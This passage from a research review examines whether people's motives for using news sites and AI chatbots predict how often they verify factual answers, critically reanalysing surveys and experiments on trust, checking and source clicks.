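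The items on information seeking covered why people shared content, for example to keep up with current events or to store valuable information, but not why they read the news. Every motive item began with the words "I share content related to COVID-19", so people who shared a lot had more reason to agree with nearly all of them. They also had more chances to share something false. Only one of the five items on sharing false news was about failing to check facts. Most of the others were about having shared something that later turned out to be made up or exaggerated, and people who never found that out would have answered no.

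Apuke and Omar's figures are also inconsistent. They describe a five-point scale, but some items have averages above 5. The three information-seeking items have the same means and standard deviations as three of the items on passing time, which looks like a copying error. The correlations are a bigger problem. The motives all correlate positively with one another and have positive coefficients, so each motive's correlation with sharing false news should be at least as large as its coefficient. But Apuke and Omar report a correlation of only 0.15 for information seeking, which is less than its coefficient of 0.24, and 0.04 for altruism. At least some of these numbers must be wrong, so the 0.24 deserves little weight.

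### How wanting information can spread errors

Apuke and Omar's explanation for their result is plausible even if the numbers are not. They argue that people stuck at home during a frightening pandemic looked for anything that might help, and shared it without much thought about whether it was true, as long as it contained some precaution. People in that position badly want information, but they want it to be quick and useful, and a false cure can look more useful than an honest statement that no cure exists.

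People who want information also come across more of it. Let $n$ be the number of stories a person reads, $s$ the share they check and $p$ the share that are false. If every check catches a false story and people believe whatever they don't check, the number of false stories they end up believing is

$$n \times (1 - s) \times p$$

Suppose that someone with a weak information motive reads 20 stories a week and checks 33% of them, while someone with a strong one reads 60 and checks 43%. If 10% of the stories are false, the first person believes about 1.3 false stories a week and the second about 3.4. The second person believes more false stories, despite checking a larger share, because they read three times as many. At these rates of checking, reading 18% more stories would cancel out the benefit of checking a larger share.

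The motive view can therefore be right about checking even if people who want information spread more errors. A study that counts the false stories people share cannot test this view unless it also counts the stories they saw. In *Stories worth sharing*, Rosu, Cosmoiu and colleagues (2023) ran an experiment with accurate and fake news about terrorism and found that information seeking was one of the significant predictors of people's willingness to share news online. That fits the idea that people who want information share more of it, whatever its quality.

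Similarly, an analyst who asks a chatbot forty factual questions a week and checks half the answers accepts more unchecked answers than a commuter who asks five and checks none.

### What chatbot users report

The closest precedent for asking a chatbot may be Yahoo! Answers, a website where people typed in questions and strangers replied. Kim (2010), in *Questioners' credibility judgments of answers in a social question and answer site*, interviewed 36 of the site's active users. According to Choi and Lim, the study found a verification rate of only 43% when people asked for information, and 15% when they wanted to start a discussion. This gap is much larger than the one in the news quiz, but it may have little to do with motives, because questions meant to start a discussion often ask for opinions, which leave little to check.

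Studies of chatbots usually measure either whether people want information or whether they check it, but not both. Dogaru, Pisică and colleagues (2025), in *The perceived impact of artificial intelligence on academic learning*, surveyed 84 students at a technical university in Bucharest in March 2024. Students who used ChatGPT in a more structured way, by asking for precise instructions and having detailed exchanges about subjects they already knew, also tended to score higher on "verification behaviour", with a correlation of 0.38.

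The verification score combines two statements: that the student asks ChatGPT for a detailed explanation when unsure, and that ChatGPT is helpful for understanding concepts. Neither involves another source, and a student who finds ChatGPT helpful may have less reason to check it. Dogaru and colleagues later treat the same score as a measure of learning gains and dependence on ChatGPT, which is nearly the opposite of verification. The questionnaire did ask how often students checked other sources when unsure, but the score doesn't include that item.

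Structured use also describes how students use ChatGPT rather than their motive for using it, and it concerns topics where they need information least. Consulting ChatGPT about unfamiliar topics is closer to an information motive, and it correlated at 0.35 with the same score. If anything, this suggests that students who want to learn something new ask ChatGPT for more explanation.

In *Use and perceptions of Artificial Intelligence among adolescents in Bradford, England*, Yap, Orben and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,443 pupils aged 12 to 15 at three schools in the 2024/25 school year and asked them directly about checking. Schoolwork was the most common purpose, with 36.6% using AI for it at least weekly, compared with 25.3% for getting information. Nearly half (47.5%) said they never verified the answers, and 9.0% said they almost always did.

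The 47.5% figure may overstate how many AI users never verify. Of the pupils, 26.5% said they never used AI for any of the purposes listed, and some of them may have also answered "never" to the question about verifying. If all of them did, only about 29% of users never verify.

Yap and colleagues don't report whether pupils who used AI for information checked it more than others did. Their figures for different groups of pupils allow only an indirect comparison.

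| | Use AI to get information at least weekly | Never verify its answers |
|---|---|---|
| **Girls** | 22.0% | 53.2% |
| **Boys** | 29.1% | 40.7% |
| **Year 8 (ages 12–13)** | 28.9% | 53.2% |
| **Year 9 (ages 13–14)** | 25.4% | 45.5% |
| **Year 10 (ages 14–15)** | 23.8% | 47.8% |

Boys used AI for information more than girls did, and a smaller share of them never checked its answers, as the motive view would predict. But Year 8 pupils also used it for information more than older pupils did, and a larger share of them never checked. Differences between groups can't show what individual pupils do. The comparison between boys and girls also fits poorly with the idea that trust reduces checking, because boys were more likely to report at least some trust in the answers (30.9%, compared with 18.9% of girls).

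People with rare diseases, and parents of children who have them, have strong reasons to look for information. Blease, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Patient and Family Perspectives on Generative AI Tools in Rare Diseases*, surveyed 115 of them, mostly in the United States, between November 2025 and January 2026. Sixty-three had used AI tools in connection with the disease, most often to look into new treatments or clinical trials. Several said they routinely checked the answers. One wrote, "Ask for sources and cross reference and challenge." Another checked the sources and compared the answers of two or more AI tools.

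Comparing answers from different AI tools is a weak check, particularly for a disease that few web pages describe accurately. Some participants caught errors only because they had unusual expertise. One parent noticed that an AI tool had misread the type of mutation in a genetic report, an error most users would have missed even if they badly wanted accurate information. Only 23 of the 115 participants had discussed AI-generated information with a clinician, which would be just over a third of the AI users if all 23 used AI.

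This survey shows that some people who want information check it carefully. It can't show that wanting information leads them to check, because nearly everyone surveyed had that motive and a great deal to lose. Blease and colleagues don't say how many people described checking. Respondents also belonged to patient networks and were unusually well educated (three-quarters had a degree).

In *From initial trust to critical reconstruction*, a study of upper secondary students learning science with AI, 17 of 21 similarly described checking the AI's answers against textbooks, websites, teachers or classmates. One asked a teacher about anything that might come up in the college entrance exam. But several skipped checking when a deadline was close, although they presumably still wanted to learn the material.

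People seem to check information much less when they work on information tasks without being asked about their checking habits. *Learning by Chatting?* (2026) analyses people's written reflections on looking for information, some of them with ChatGPT. Three mentioned that they intended to verify what they had found, but none of the three described doing it. In *Blending Queries and Conversations* (2025), participants who used only a chat tool barely tried to verify its answers, while those who also used web search verified in more of their tasks. Even then, the most common kind of verification was judging whether a source seemed trustworthy, without comparing sources.

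### Whether the news result carries over

No study appears to measure both people's motives for using a chatbot and how much they check its answers. *AI Dependence and Self-Reported Creativity Among Chinese College Students* uses a twelve-item scale that scores instrumental, entertainment, social and escape motives separately. One item is about using AI to find information, but the study's outcomes are dependence and creativity. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) records people checking a chatbot's answers and reports that existing trust in chatbots is the strongest predictor of checking.

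*Consumer and Patient Health Information Seeking With Generative AI Tools*, a review of health research, found that most studies measured people's intention or willingness to use AI, and that researchers had examined verification unevenly. *When Should I Trust This?* also describes large studies of how people verify chatbots' answers as scarce. Du's survey of Chinese students comes close to testing whether people who want information check it more, but it measured the intention to verify and covered only one purpose, learning.

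A proper test would score people on each motive, give them all the same factual answers, and record whether they opened another source. It would need more than 700 people to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one in the news quiz. Most chatbot studies with questions about checking are far smaller.

Until someone runs such a study, the news quiz is the best available guide, but there are good reasons to expect a different result with chatbots. People taking the quiz were told to look out for fake news, whereas chatbots present their answers as help. Nearly everyone who asks a chatbot a factual question also wants information to some degree, so their motives differ less, which makes it harder to predict from motive who checks.

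The most serious difference is what counted as checking. The quiz showed people a headline they hadn't asked for, and they could search the web to find out about it. With a chatbot, asking the question takes the place of that search, and checking the answer is a further step. Someone taking the quiz today could paste every headline into ChatGPT, accept each answer, and count as a searcher. The result may therefore be better evidence that people who want information will ask a chatbot than that they will check what it tells them.

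Some people who want information do seem to check it, since patients, parents and students all describe doing so. The evidence that they check more than other people is much weaker. It is mainly a small, self-reported difference among Americans reading news headlines in 2017, and nobody has yet shown that the difference holds for chatbot answers.

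## Does checking depend on the person or on the answer?

An analyst who asks a chatbot about Norwegian suffrage for a report may ask it about a costume drama on the way home. If people's motives determine what they check, and motives change with the task, we would expect the analyst to check the answer for the report but not the other one. If checking is a fixed habit, the analyst would treat both answers the same way. The news quiz compared different people, so it can't distinguish between these possibilities. Researchers would need to observe how the same people handle several answers.

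### Six questions and a browser extension

*The Decision to Verify*, by Mert Yazan, Frederik Situmeang and Suzan Verberne, reports an experiment in which 199 online participants answered six multiple-choice questions, with a bonus of 10p a question. Each question appeared with a chatbot's answer already on the page. After answering, participants had to say which option the chatbot had chosen, so nearly everyone must have read its answer.

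The questions were obscure, and each had a tempting wrong answer. One asked which non-primate animals were the first to recognise themselves in a mirror. The right answer was bottlenose dolphins, but a later study of elephants is more famous, so the chatbot's wrong answer was Asian elephants. Another asked which single man-eating animal had killed the most people. The wrong answer was a mosquito, and the right one was a tigress that lived in Nepal and northern India in the late nineteenth century.

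The chatbot gave each person three right answers and three wrong ones, in a random pattern. The researchers edited the right and wrong answers to look alike, and both came with working links. They randomly assigned each person either a neutral chatbot or a warm one, which opened with "Amazing question!" and used emojis.

Participants could also ask the chatbot follow-up questions or use any other source, and a button on the page opened a Google search. A browser extension recorded every page they opened, so the study didn't rely on their memories. Below, "ordinary web pages" means all pages except chatbots and AI summaries.

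On any one question, about 55% of people opened an ordinary web page, but most people checked either all of the answers or none. If everyone had had the same 55% chance each time, nearly all of them would have checked some answers and not others.

| Questions for which a person opened an ordinary web page | People observed | People expected if everyone had the same chance |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | 63 | About 2 |
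| **One to five** | 54 | About 192 |
| **All six** | 82 | About 6 |

The links in the chatbot's answers made little difference to checking. People opened only about 1% of the ordinary pages they visited through these links, so those who checked nearly always did their own search.

The figure of 63 is probably too low. Yazan and colleagues excluded anyone who agreed with the chatbot on every question and finished the survey in under five minutes, and these people presumably checked very little. Most people who started the survey quit when they learned they had to install the extension. Those who stayed may have been more diligent than most, and they knew the researchers were recording them.

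### Measuring the difference between people

The researchers used a statistical model that lets the tendency to check vary by person and by question. The model works in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between the chance of checking and the chance of not checking. A value of 0 means a 50% chance of checking, 2 means about 88%, and −2 means about 12%.

On this scale, the variance between people was 28.50 and the variance between questions was 0.00. Some randomness remains each time a person faces a question, and in this kind of model its variance is always $\pi^2/3$, or about 3.29. The share of the variation that lies between people is therefore

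$$\frac{28.50}{28.50 + 0.00 + 3.29} \approx 0.90$$

A variance of 28.50 is very large. In the model, a person one standard deviation above the average has a more than 99% chance of opening a page for any given question, while a person one standard deviation below has a less than 1% chance.

The 90% figure applies to the model's scale, which stretches the difference between someone who nearly always checks and someone who always does. In the raw data on who opened a page for which question, differences between people still account for at least 70% of the variation.

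Whether the chatbot's answer was right made almost no difference to checking (0.02). Participants rated their familiarity with the topics at about 2 out of 7, and the researchers had removed most outward differences between right and wrong answers, so people had little reason to suspect the wrong answers more than the right ones.

The estimate is also imprecise, because it depends mostly on the 54 people with mixed records. If someone has a 50% chance of checking a wrong answer, their chance of checking a right one could plausibly be anywhere from 38% to 63%.

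One judgement about the particular question did predict checking. People opened ordinary pages more often when they thought the question was hard for the chatbot (0.41 in log-odds for each standard deviation). A rating one standard deviation higher corresponds to a rise in the chance of checking from 50% to 60%, or from 1% to about 1.5%. But people gave this rating after answering, so some may have decided the question was hard for the chatbot because they had looked it up and found a different answer.

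### How much of the difference is trust

Trust in chatbots had a much larger coefficient, −2.72. Someone with average trust and a 50% chance of checking would have only a 6% chance if their trust were one standard deviation higher. People with more trust also sent more messages to the experiment's own chatbot, so when they did have doubts, they tended to raise them with the chatbot that had given the answer.

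Even so, trust leaves most of the difference between people unexplained. A predictor with a coefficient of −2.72 adds about $2.72^2$, or 7.4, to the variance between people. The 28.50 is what remains after the model has taken trust into account, so trust explains roughly a fifth of the total:

$$\frac{7.4}{7.4 + 28.5} \approx 0.21$$

Even a fifth may be an overestimate, because Yazan and colleagues measured what they call people's prior trust after the six questions. By then, people who had looked things up had several chances to discover that the chatbot was wrong half the time. Some of them may have trusted it less because they had checked, which would produce the same negative coefficient.

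Knowledge of chatbots didn't explain the rest. The researchers asked people how familiar they were with seven terms, such as "token" and "hallucination". People who knew more of the terms did not open ordinary pages significantly more often.

Motives might explain some of it, but we can't tell from this experiment. Everyone had the same task and the same small bonus, and nobody asked participants why they used chatbots in ordinary life. One person may have joined for the money and another because they like quizzes. The experiment is also a poor test of whether conversation changes people's motives, because about 60% of participants never sent the chatbot a message.

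### Accepting an answer is less of a habit

People were less consistent in whether they agreed with the chatbot than in whether they checked it. For agreement, the variance was 2.00 between people and 0.09 between questions, and differences between people accounted for only about 37% of the total variation. People agreed more often with right answers than with wrong ones, and much less often when they thought the question was hard for the chatbot. The analyst might therefore never look anything up and still accept one date and reject another.

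The chatbot's warm style made people more likely to accept wrong answers, but it had no significant effect on whether they checked by opening other pages. It raised the log-odds of agreeing with a wrong answer by 0.72, which about doubles the odds ($e^{0.72} \approx 2.05$). In the statistical model, a typical person's chance of accepting a wrong answer rises from about 35% to 53%.

That result is imprecise, as the true increase in the odds could plausibly be as small as 8% or as large as a factor of nearly four. Yazan and colleagues emphasise that warmth had a significant effect only when the chatbot was wrong, but the estimate for right answers was almost the same size (0.66) and only just missed significance. A friendly tone probably makes people slightly more willing to agree whether the chatbot is right or wrong. Yazan and colleagues also describe the effect as subconscious because only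 seven people mentioned the chatbot's tone when explaining their decisions. But four of those seven held the tone against the chatbot, and people often leave things they noticed out of a short written answer.

### When looking things up didn't help

A right answer from the chatbot multiplied people's odds of answering correctly by almost eight. Opening ordinary web pages did not detectably improve their accuracy, whether the chatbot was right or wrong.

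The choice of questions helps to explain this. Yazan and colleagues looked for questions on which sources conflict, because current chatbots answered most easier ones correctly. For example, they counted Colombia as the right answer to a question about plant species, but Wikipedia's list of countries with the most varied wildlife gave Venezuela more. Participants did worst on a question about the year in which a country first recognised internet access as a basic human right. The researchers counted 2009 (France) as correct but acknowledge a case for 2000 (Estonia). Someone checking a pharmacy's opening hours would find a much clearer answer.

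People who opened more AI tools were more accurate, and the researchers suggest consulting a second AI to verify the first. Their follow-up analysis weakens this advice. Accuracy was clearly associated with how many AI sources a person generally used (0.29), but not with using more than usual on a particular occasion (0.00). If a second AI corrected mistakes, people should have done better on the questions for which they consulted one. People who use several AI tools may just be better at this kind of question.

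Trust made people more accurate when the chatbot was right and less accurate when it was wrong. With equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the two effects roughly cancelled out.

### What people say prompts them to check

*When Should I Trust This?*, by Greta Warren and colleagues, includes a survey of 1,000 American adults who used a chatbot at least monthly. Of these, 947 said they checked answers some of the time, 39 said they never did, and 14 said they always did.

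Three of the study's six authors list Meta as their affiliation and one lists OpenAI. Both companies make chatbots that the survey covered and might welcome the finding that most users check the answers. The other two authors are at the University of Copenhagen, and public research funds paid for part of the work.

The survey's wording makes the middle group very large. Respondents rated how often they took each of seven steps, from "never" to "always". Someone who rarely discusses an answer with a friend and takes none of the other steps apparently counts as checking some of the time. One of the steps was asking the chatbot how confident it was, which isn't really checking.

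People could choose more than one reason for checking. The most common were to make sure for themselves that the information was accurate (58.5%) and to make sure it was accurate before sharing it (52.2%). The next most common were testing the chatbot's accuracy (39.8%) and the subject being important or high-stakes (38.9%).

Almost anyone who checks an answer wants to know if it is accurate, whatever made them ask. So the 58.5% who wanted accuracy for themselves didn't necessarily have an information motive, although they seem to. The survey also doesn't compare how often people checked by their reason for asking.

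When asked for which topics it would be important to know that a chatbot was unsure, 79% of respondents chose health, 59% chose everyday information such as recipes, and 42% chose role-play, entertainment or games. This fits the idea that people want more certainty when more is at stake, although people who want a warning may not act on it.

In *Trust it or not*, Ou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) interviewed users of generative AI and found four things that led them to assess an answer: a violated expectation, features of the task, personal involvement and pre-existing attitudes. An answer violates an expectation when, for example, it gives a different date from the one the analyst remembers. This depends on both the answer and what the person already knows. Task features change from one question to the next, while attitudes belong to the person. Personal involvement could depend on the person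 or the question, since the same analyst may care a great deal about a medical question and very little about a film.

Ou and colleagues also found ways people assess answers without consulting another source. Some judge whether the content is coherent or rely on their own expertise, and others question the chatbot further. An interviewee could sincerely describe all of this as verifying an answer, while a browser extension would record no visits to outside pages.

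Participants in the experiment by Yazan and colleagues described themselves much as the survey respondents did. At the end, the researchers asked them how they had decided whether to trust or doubt the chatbot. Thirty-three said they had always checked, 51 didn't mention checking, and 115 described checking under certain conditions, often when an answer sounded wrong.

But only 54 people had a mixed record, so at least 61 of the 115 had opened ordinary web pages for every question or for none. Some of them may have been selective about using AI tools instead. Others may have described what they usually do, or what they did when two sources disagreed. Even so, many people who thought they were choosing which answers to check had behaved the same way each time.

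### Labels and reminders

If people judged each answer separately, signs of doubt on the screen should make them more careful. Warren and colleagues tested several such signs on 5,151 American adults. Each person saw a screenshot of one chatbot answer about caring for a house plant, calculating an acceleration, or dosing a blood pressure drug. Half the versions were wrong. The wrong medical answer gave a starting dose five times too high.

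Some screenshots had no label. Others had source icons, a high or low confidence label, a confidence score of 85% or 30%, or source icons with a sentence about how much the sources agreed. Participants rated the answer's accuracy from 1 to 5, then learned whether the answer was right.

Among people who saw some indication of confidence, high confidence raised the average rating from 3.62 to 3.77. Whether the answer was right made about as much difference, and so did whether it was about medicine or about plants or mechanics. These effects are small, each accounting for less than 1% of the variation in people's ratings. The remaining variation includes chance and differences between people, which the experiment can't separate because each person rated only one answer.

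The experiment measured what people thought of a screenshot. Participants had no reason to look anything up, and the researchers didn't record whether they did. The results suggest that the topic and the label can slightly change how likely people think an error is, but they don't show that the change would be enough to make anyone check.

Learning whether the answer was right had a far larger effect. Trust in the chatbot rose by 0.45 points on a five-point scale when participants learned the answer was right and fell by 1.42 when they learned it was wrong. If discovering one error can lower trust this much, participants who noticed three chatbot errors before Yazan and colleagues measured their trust may well have reported less trust as a result.

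Interviews with eight users aged 16 to 29 suggest why labels have such weak average effects. One said a confidence rating would show "how much research I should put in myself". Another assumed that high confidence meant the chatbot had already double-checked the answer, so they wouldn't need to. Both would probably check less after seeing a high rating. But someone who reads 85% as the chance that the answer is right still has a reason to check a drug dose, unlike someone who thinks the chatbot has already checked it.

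Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried a more direct reminder in *Effects of a Safety User Interface Bundle on Verification Intentions*. They showed 200 Chinese adults aged 60 or over two screenshots, one about a travel or service decision and one about sleep and tiredness. Half also saw source labels and a note recommending that they check authoritative sources and consult a professional where appropriate.

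| | Without the reminder | With the reminder |
|---|---|---|
| **Intention to check (out of 7)** | 4.41 | 4.72 |
| **Intention to rely on the answer (out of 7)** | 5.03 | 4.97 |
| **Opened a panel of source information at least once** | 27% | 42% |

The reminder raised people's intention to check, though it may also have revealed which answer the researchers wanted. The difference in whether people opened the panel looks larger but is less certain. Thirty per cent of the people who saw the reminder had been to college, compared with 14% of the others. After the researchers adjusted for factors such as education, the odds of opening the panel could plausibly have been anything from 5% lower to more than three times higher with the reminder.

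The same figures also give evidence of how consistent individuals were. Fifty-five people opened the panel after the travel question, 49 after the sleep question, and 69 at least once, so 35 must have opened it both times (55 + 49 − 69). Of those who opened it after the travel question, 64% also opened it after the sleep question, compared with only 10% of the others. The gap is about as wide within each group, so the reminder doesn't explain it.

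The topic made little difference, since 27.5% of people opened the panel for travel and 24.5% for sleep. However, both topics were low-stakes, and neither answer contained an error. Yu and colleagues also caution that people may have opened the panel out of curiosity about it. The panel contained very little information, and reading it is very different from comparing an answer with an official website.

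### How often people click through to the news

*Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), a chapter of the Reuters Institute's annual survey of news audiences, covers many more people. Across 27 countries and territories, 4% of respondents said they always or often click through from a chatbot to the original news source, compared with 19% for search engines and 17% for social media.

The 4% who clicked are a share of everyone in the survey, and only 9% of respondents used chatbots for news. Press Gazette, a trade publication for journalists, reports that 42% of those users clicked. In the Reuters Institute's podcast about the chapter, *How people are using AI chatbots for news* (2026), co-author Amy Ross Arguedas explains that the low overall figure mostly reflects how few people use chatbots for news. The 19% for search engines is also a share of everyone surveyed, including people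 who don't use them for news, so it can't be compared with the 42%.

The misreading has already entered the research literature. Cho and Lim (2026), in *How Source Attribution Visualization Shapes User Attention and Preference*, cite the 4% as evidence of "verification-free consumption at a global scale". The survey is poor evidence for that, because 42% of users in it say they regularly open the source. (Cho and Lim are not the Choi and Lim who surveyed South Korean news readers.)

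Clicking through from a chatbot's answer isn't good evidence of widespread checking. Among chatbot users who clicked through, 51% said they wanted more detail. The Decoder, a news site about AI, reports from the survey's chart that 44% wanted to verify the facts and 43% wanted to check the source. So more than half of those who clicked didn't name verifying the facts as a reason. But chatbot users were more likely to name it than people who clicked from search engines or social media, so they may have had more doubts about what they had read.

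The share of users who regularly click ranged from 26% in Denmark to 56% in South Korea. Nobody knows how much of this difference reflects people's habits, the news available to them, or the way they answer surveys. The Reuters Institute warns that people may misremember how often they click or give the answer that sounds responsible. Participants in Kim and colleagues' experiment claimed to have read linked sources about twice as often as they clicked on any. If news users exaggerated as much, the 42% would fall to about 20%.

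### How far measurement explains the conflict

Self-reports and logs can both be wrong. People exaggerate their checking, or count a moment's thought as a check. Logs include pages that someone opened but never read, and they omit anything the person did on a phone or in another browser.

Logs can also miss reading that involves no clicks. Cho and Lim tracked the eyes of 23 students as they read simulated chatbot answers with four different layouts for sources. Layout strongly affected how soon the students noticed the sources and how long they looked at them, but they rated the layouts almost equally. They looked at separate cards and panels about twice as long as at small labels at the ends of sentences, although more of them named the labels as their favourite. Cho and Lim suspect that the students spent some of the extra time working out which source belonged to which sentence. A long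 look at a source, like a click on it, therefore doesn't always mean that someone checked it carefully.

These errors affect how much checking researchers find, but they don't explain very well why checking looks selective in self-reports but habitual in logs. A simpler explanation is that surveys cover a much longer period than experiments, months rather than minutes.

Suppose someone checks one answer in a hundred and has asked a chatbot 300 questions. The chance that they have checked at least one answer is $1 - 0.99^{300}$, or about 95%. They can truthfully tell a survey that they check sometimes, and so can someone who checks 99 answers in a hundred, or anyone in between. A result of 94.7% is therefore compatible with very strong habits.

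Six questions have the opposite limitation, because they are too few to reliably reveal rare exceptions to a person's habit. A person who checks 5% of answers has a 74% chance of checking none out of six, and a person who checks 95% has the same chance of checking all six. Many of the 82 people who opened a page every time, and of the 63 who never did, may therefore make occasional exceptions. Those exceptions may well be what they remember when a researcher asks what prompts them to check.

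People are also likely to explain their behaviour by pointing to a situation. Someone who once looked up a drug dose can say that the stakes were high. Having accepted the previous fifty answers without thinking about them is harder to notice and less flattering to report. The survey by Warren and colleagues offered respondents a more personal reason, not trusting AI very much, but it wasn't among the three most common choices.

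### How far the choice of questions explains it

Laboratory questions are also much more alike than the questions people ask in everyday life. Yazan and colleagues used six questions with the same bonus, format and search button, so the consequences of a mistake and the effort of checking, which matter under the decision rule for checking, were nearly constant. A variance of zero between such questions means that people didn't treat one piece of trivia differently from another, but they might still treat a question about a drug dose differently.

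A little arithmetic shows how much this could matter. Suppose a person has a 1% chance of checking a piece of trivia and a 50% chance of checking a dose. The difference is about 4.6 in log-odds, nearly as large as the standard deviation of 5.33 between people in the experiment. If everyday questions varied as much as people did, the share of the variation between people would fall from 90% to

$$\frac{28.50}{28.50 + 28.50 + 3.29} \approx 0.47$$

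No one has measured how much everyday questions vary in this respect. Some evidence suggests that answers matter when they differ visibly, as with Kim and colleagues' expressions of doubt and Spatharioti and colleagues' red numbers. In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, as in much ordinary use, a wrong answer looked just like a right one.

Consistent behaviour in a single sitting also may not reflect a lasting personal trait. Participants spent about 20 minutes on the whole survey. A person could decide at the start that the answers to a quiz with a bonus are worth looking up, or that 10p isn't worth the trouble, and then follow that decision for all six questions. The same person might decide differently when planning a holiday or reading a prescription.

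This possibility favours the motive view most, because a person's reason for asking might determine which policy they adopt. It is equally compatible with the view that trust and effort determine the policy, since the stakes and the ease of checking also differ between a quiz and a prescription. The experiment is, however, evidence against the idea that people weigh up each answer separately as it arrives, because most participants didn't do so even though half the answers were wrong.

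Researchers could test whether people carry the same checking habit from task to task by leaving the extension running for a month while people ask their own questions. Before each question, participants would note why they are asking and how serious a mistake would be. If the analyst opened a second source for work and medical questions but not for questions about costume dramas, the researchers could then compare work questions with private ones where a mistake would be equally serious. That comparison would show whether what a person checks depends on the motive or the stakes.

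## Do social and entertainment motives affect belief in factual answers?

People who never look anything up still have to decide whether to believe what a chatbot tells them. Suppose the commuter has been happily discussing the costume drama with a chatbot for half an hour when it gives 1907 as the date. In Palmgreen and Rayburn's formula, how much the commuter values the chatbot's company and how accurate they think it is are separate numbers, so enjoying the conversation should not make them more likely to believe the date. They may check less because an error would matter little to them, but that doesn't mean they think the date is right.

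On both rival views, social and entertainment motives should have some effect on belief in factual answers, because a pleasant manner may raise trust and a pleasant conversation may change what people want. If training a chatbot to be good company makes its answers less accurate, people could also come to believe more false answers without judging them any differently.

### Emotional attachment and trust

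In July and August 2025, Bingbing Zhang and Nihar Sreepada surveyed 900 American adults who used generative AI at least twice a week. Their article appears in *Exploring Engagement With Complex Information* (2026), a special issue of Media and Communication on AI as a source of information. Respondents rated their emotional bond with generative AI on four seven-point scales. The average was 2.73, well below the midpoint of 4, so the typical respondent felt little attachment. Respondents also rated seven statements about trust and reported how often they used generative AI for four kinds of information.

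People who were one standard deviation more attached scored 0.26 standard deviations higher on trust, after the researchers accounted for age, education, AI literacy, perceived risk and how often people sought information. Attachment and trust each predicted how often people asked:

| Kind of information | Coefficient for attachment | Coefficient for trust |
|---|---|---|
| **Personal advice** | 0.30 | 0.27 |
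| **Politics** | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| **Health** | 0.13 | 0.33 |
| **Science** | 0.09 | 0.17 |

Attachment mattered most for personal advice, where company and information are hard to separate, and least for science, the category closest to a plain factual question. Adding attachment to the model explained another 6.4% of the variation in how often people sought advice, but only 0.8% for science.

Zhang and Sreepada also estimated how much of the link runs through trust. Each extra point of attachment went with 0.366 points more trust, and each extra point of trust with 0.442 points more information seeking. The indirect effect is therefore

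$$0.366 \times 0.442 \approx 0.16$$

The direct effect was about 0.20, so trust accounts for a little under half of the total effect. That fits the view that trust is the deciding factor, but the survey measured how often people ask chatbots questions, not whether they believe the answers. Attachment also isn't a motive, since someone who opened a chatbot only for recipes can become attached to it.

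Attachment and trust were more closely linked among people who saw AI as risky (0.42 points of trust per point of attachment) than among people who saw little risk (0.29). The researchers had expected the opposite. They suggest that an emotional bond can override worries. A simpler explanation is that people who see little risk already trust AI fairly well, so attachment has less room to increase their trust.

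### Students who found ChatGPT entertaining

Lee, Ryu and colleagues (2025) measured motives directly in *Motivations and Affordances of ChatGPT Usage for College Students' Learning*. They surveyed 154 South Korean students from two classes on the same subject, 48 in 2023 and 106 in 2024. The professor, one of the researchers, had encouraged the 2023 class to try ChatGPT for coursework.

Students with a stronger entertainment motive trusted ChatGPT more (coefficient 0.35), as did those who used it as a study guide (0.18). Uses and gratifications theory doesn't obviously explain why an entertainment motive would predict trust better than studying does.

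Both links weakened when the researchers accounted for how useful and easy to use students found ChatGPT. The coefficients fell to 0.18 for entertainment and −0.07 for study guidance, and neither was statistically significant. Perceived usefulness had a coefficient of 0.44. The sample is small, so the remaining effect of entertainment could plausibly range from slightly below zero to about 0.4.

Finding ChatGPT useful may lead students both to enjoy it and to trust it, without enjoyment itself affecting trust. Or enjoying ChatGPT may make it seem more useful, and therefore more trustworthy. Controlling for usefulness would then remove part of enjoyment's effect on trust. The survey results would be the same in both cases.

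The measure of trust is a bigger problem. Lee and colleagues quote only one item from it, "I feel interaction with ChatGPT is secure enough", and they interpret the result as trust in ChatGPT's safety and information security. A student can feel secure using ChatGPT and still doubt the dates it gives in an answer.

### Liking a chatbot that makes a mistake

In *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust*, Sen and Lee (2026) measured belief in particular claims. They had 120 people talk for about 15 minutes with Drew, a friendly chatbot that asked about their day and told them Italian was its favourite cuisine. Drew then made a false claim, for example that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron. After more small talk, participants got a correction from Drew, an "expert" chatbot called Dr. Kerry, or a web page.

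All three corrections reduced belief in the false claim by about the same amount. People who felt more connected to Drew changed their minds more, but only when Drew made the correction. Their social bond with Drew seems to have affected a factual belief, although here it helped them get the facts right.

The group in which Drew corrected itself also rated it more trustworthy, at 5.59 out of 7 compared with about 4.8 in the other two groups, even though Drew made the same mistakes in all three.

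The evidence on connection is weaker than the evidence on corrections, because Sen and Lee assigned the corrections at random but only measured how connected people felt. Drew was friendly to everyone, and the average score for liking it was above 6 out of 7 in every group, so the study mostly compares people who liked Drew with people who liked it even more. Sen and Lee did not test an unfriendly Drew, so their results can't show whether the small talk made people believe the claim about spinach in the first place.

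### Dependence and overreliance

Studies link dependence on AI to social and emotional motives. But dependence, meaning use that a person finds hard to control or do without, is different from overreliance. A student who can't start an essay without ChatGPT may still check every date in it, while someone who asks ChatGPT one question a month may accept a date without checking it.

*AI Dependence and Self-Reported Creativity Among Chinese College Students* surveyed 5,764 students at 37 universities. Its measure of dependence included the statement "I feel anxious and upset when I cannot use artificial intelligence", which has nothing to do with whether the AI's answers are right.

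| Motive | Average score (1–4) | Correlation with dependence | Correlation with instrumental motive |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Instrumental** | 2.77 | 0.15 | – |
| **Entertainment** | 2.32 | 0.21 | 0.37 |
| **Social** | 1.54 | 0.54 | 0.11 |
| **Escape** | 1.47 | 0.62 | 0.04 |

Dependence scores share about 38% of their variation (the squared correlation) with scores for the escape motive, but only 2% with scores for the instrumental motive, which includes looking for information. Some of the overlap with escape may come from the wording, since the questions about dependence and escape both ask about distress.

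The last column partly supports the idea that motives are separate. Students who used AI for company were only slightly more likely than others to use it for information. But the social and escape motives correlated at 0.79, so the questionnaire barely distinguishes wanting company from wanting to escape one's problems.

*Always Want to Use it for Everything* found that emotional motives were weaker among young Americans. Of 290 users aged 18 to 25, 74 considered themselves dependent. Besides wanting an easier life, they reported more often than other users that they used chatbots to improve their abilities, to manage their feelings, and to enjoy getting to know the chatbot. Yet the typical dependent user "somewhat disagreed" that they used chatbots to manage feelings, while the typical non-dependent user "strongly disagreed". Only five of the 74 reported using chatbots for companionship.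 The researchers counted only large differences between the groups, so weaker links with other motives may exist.

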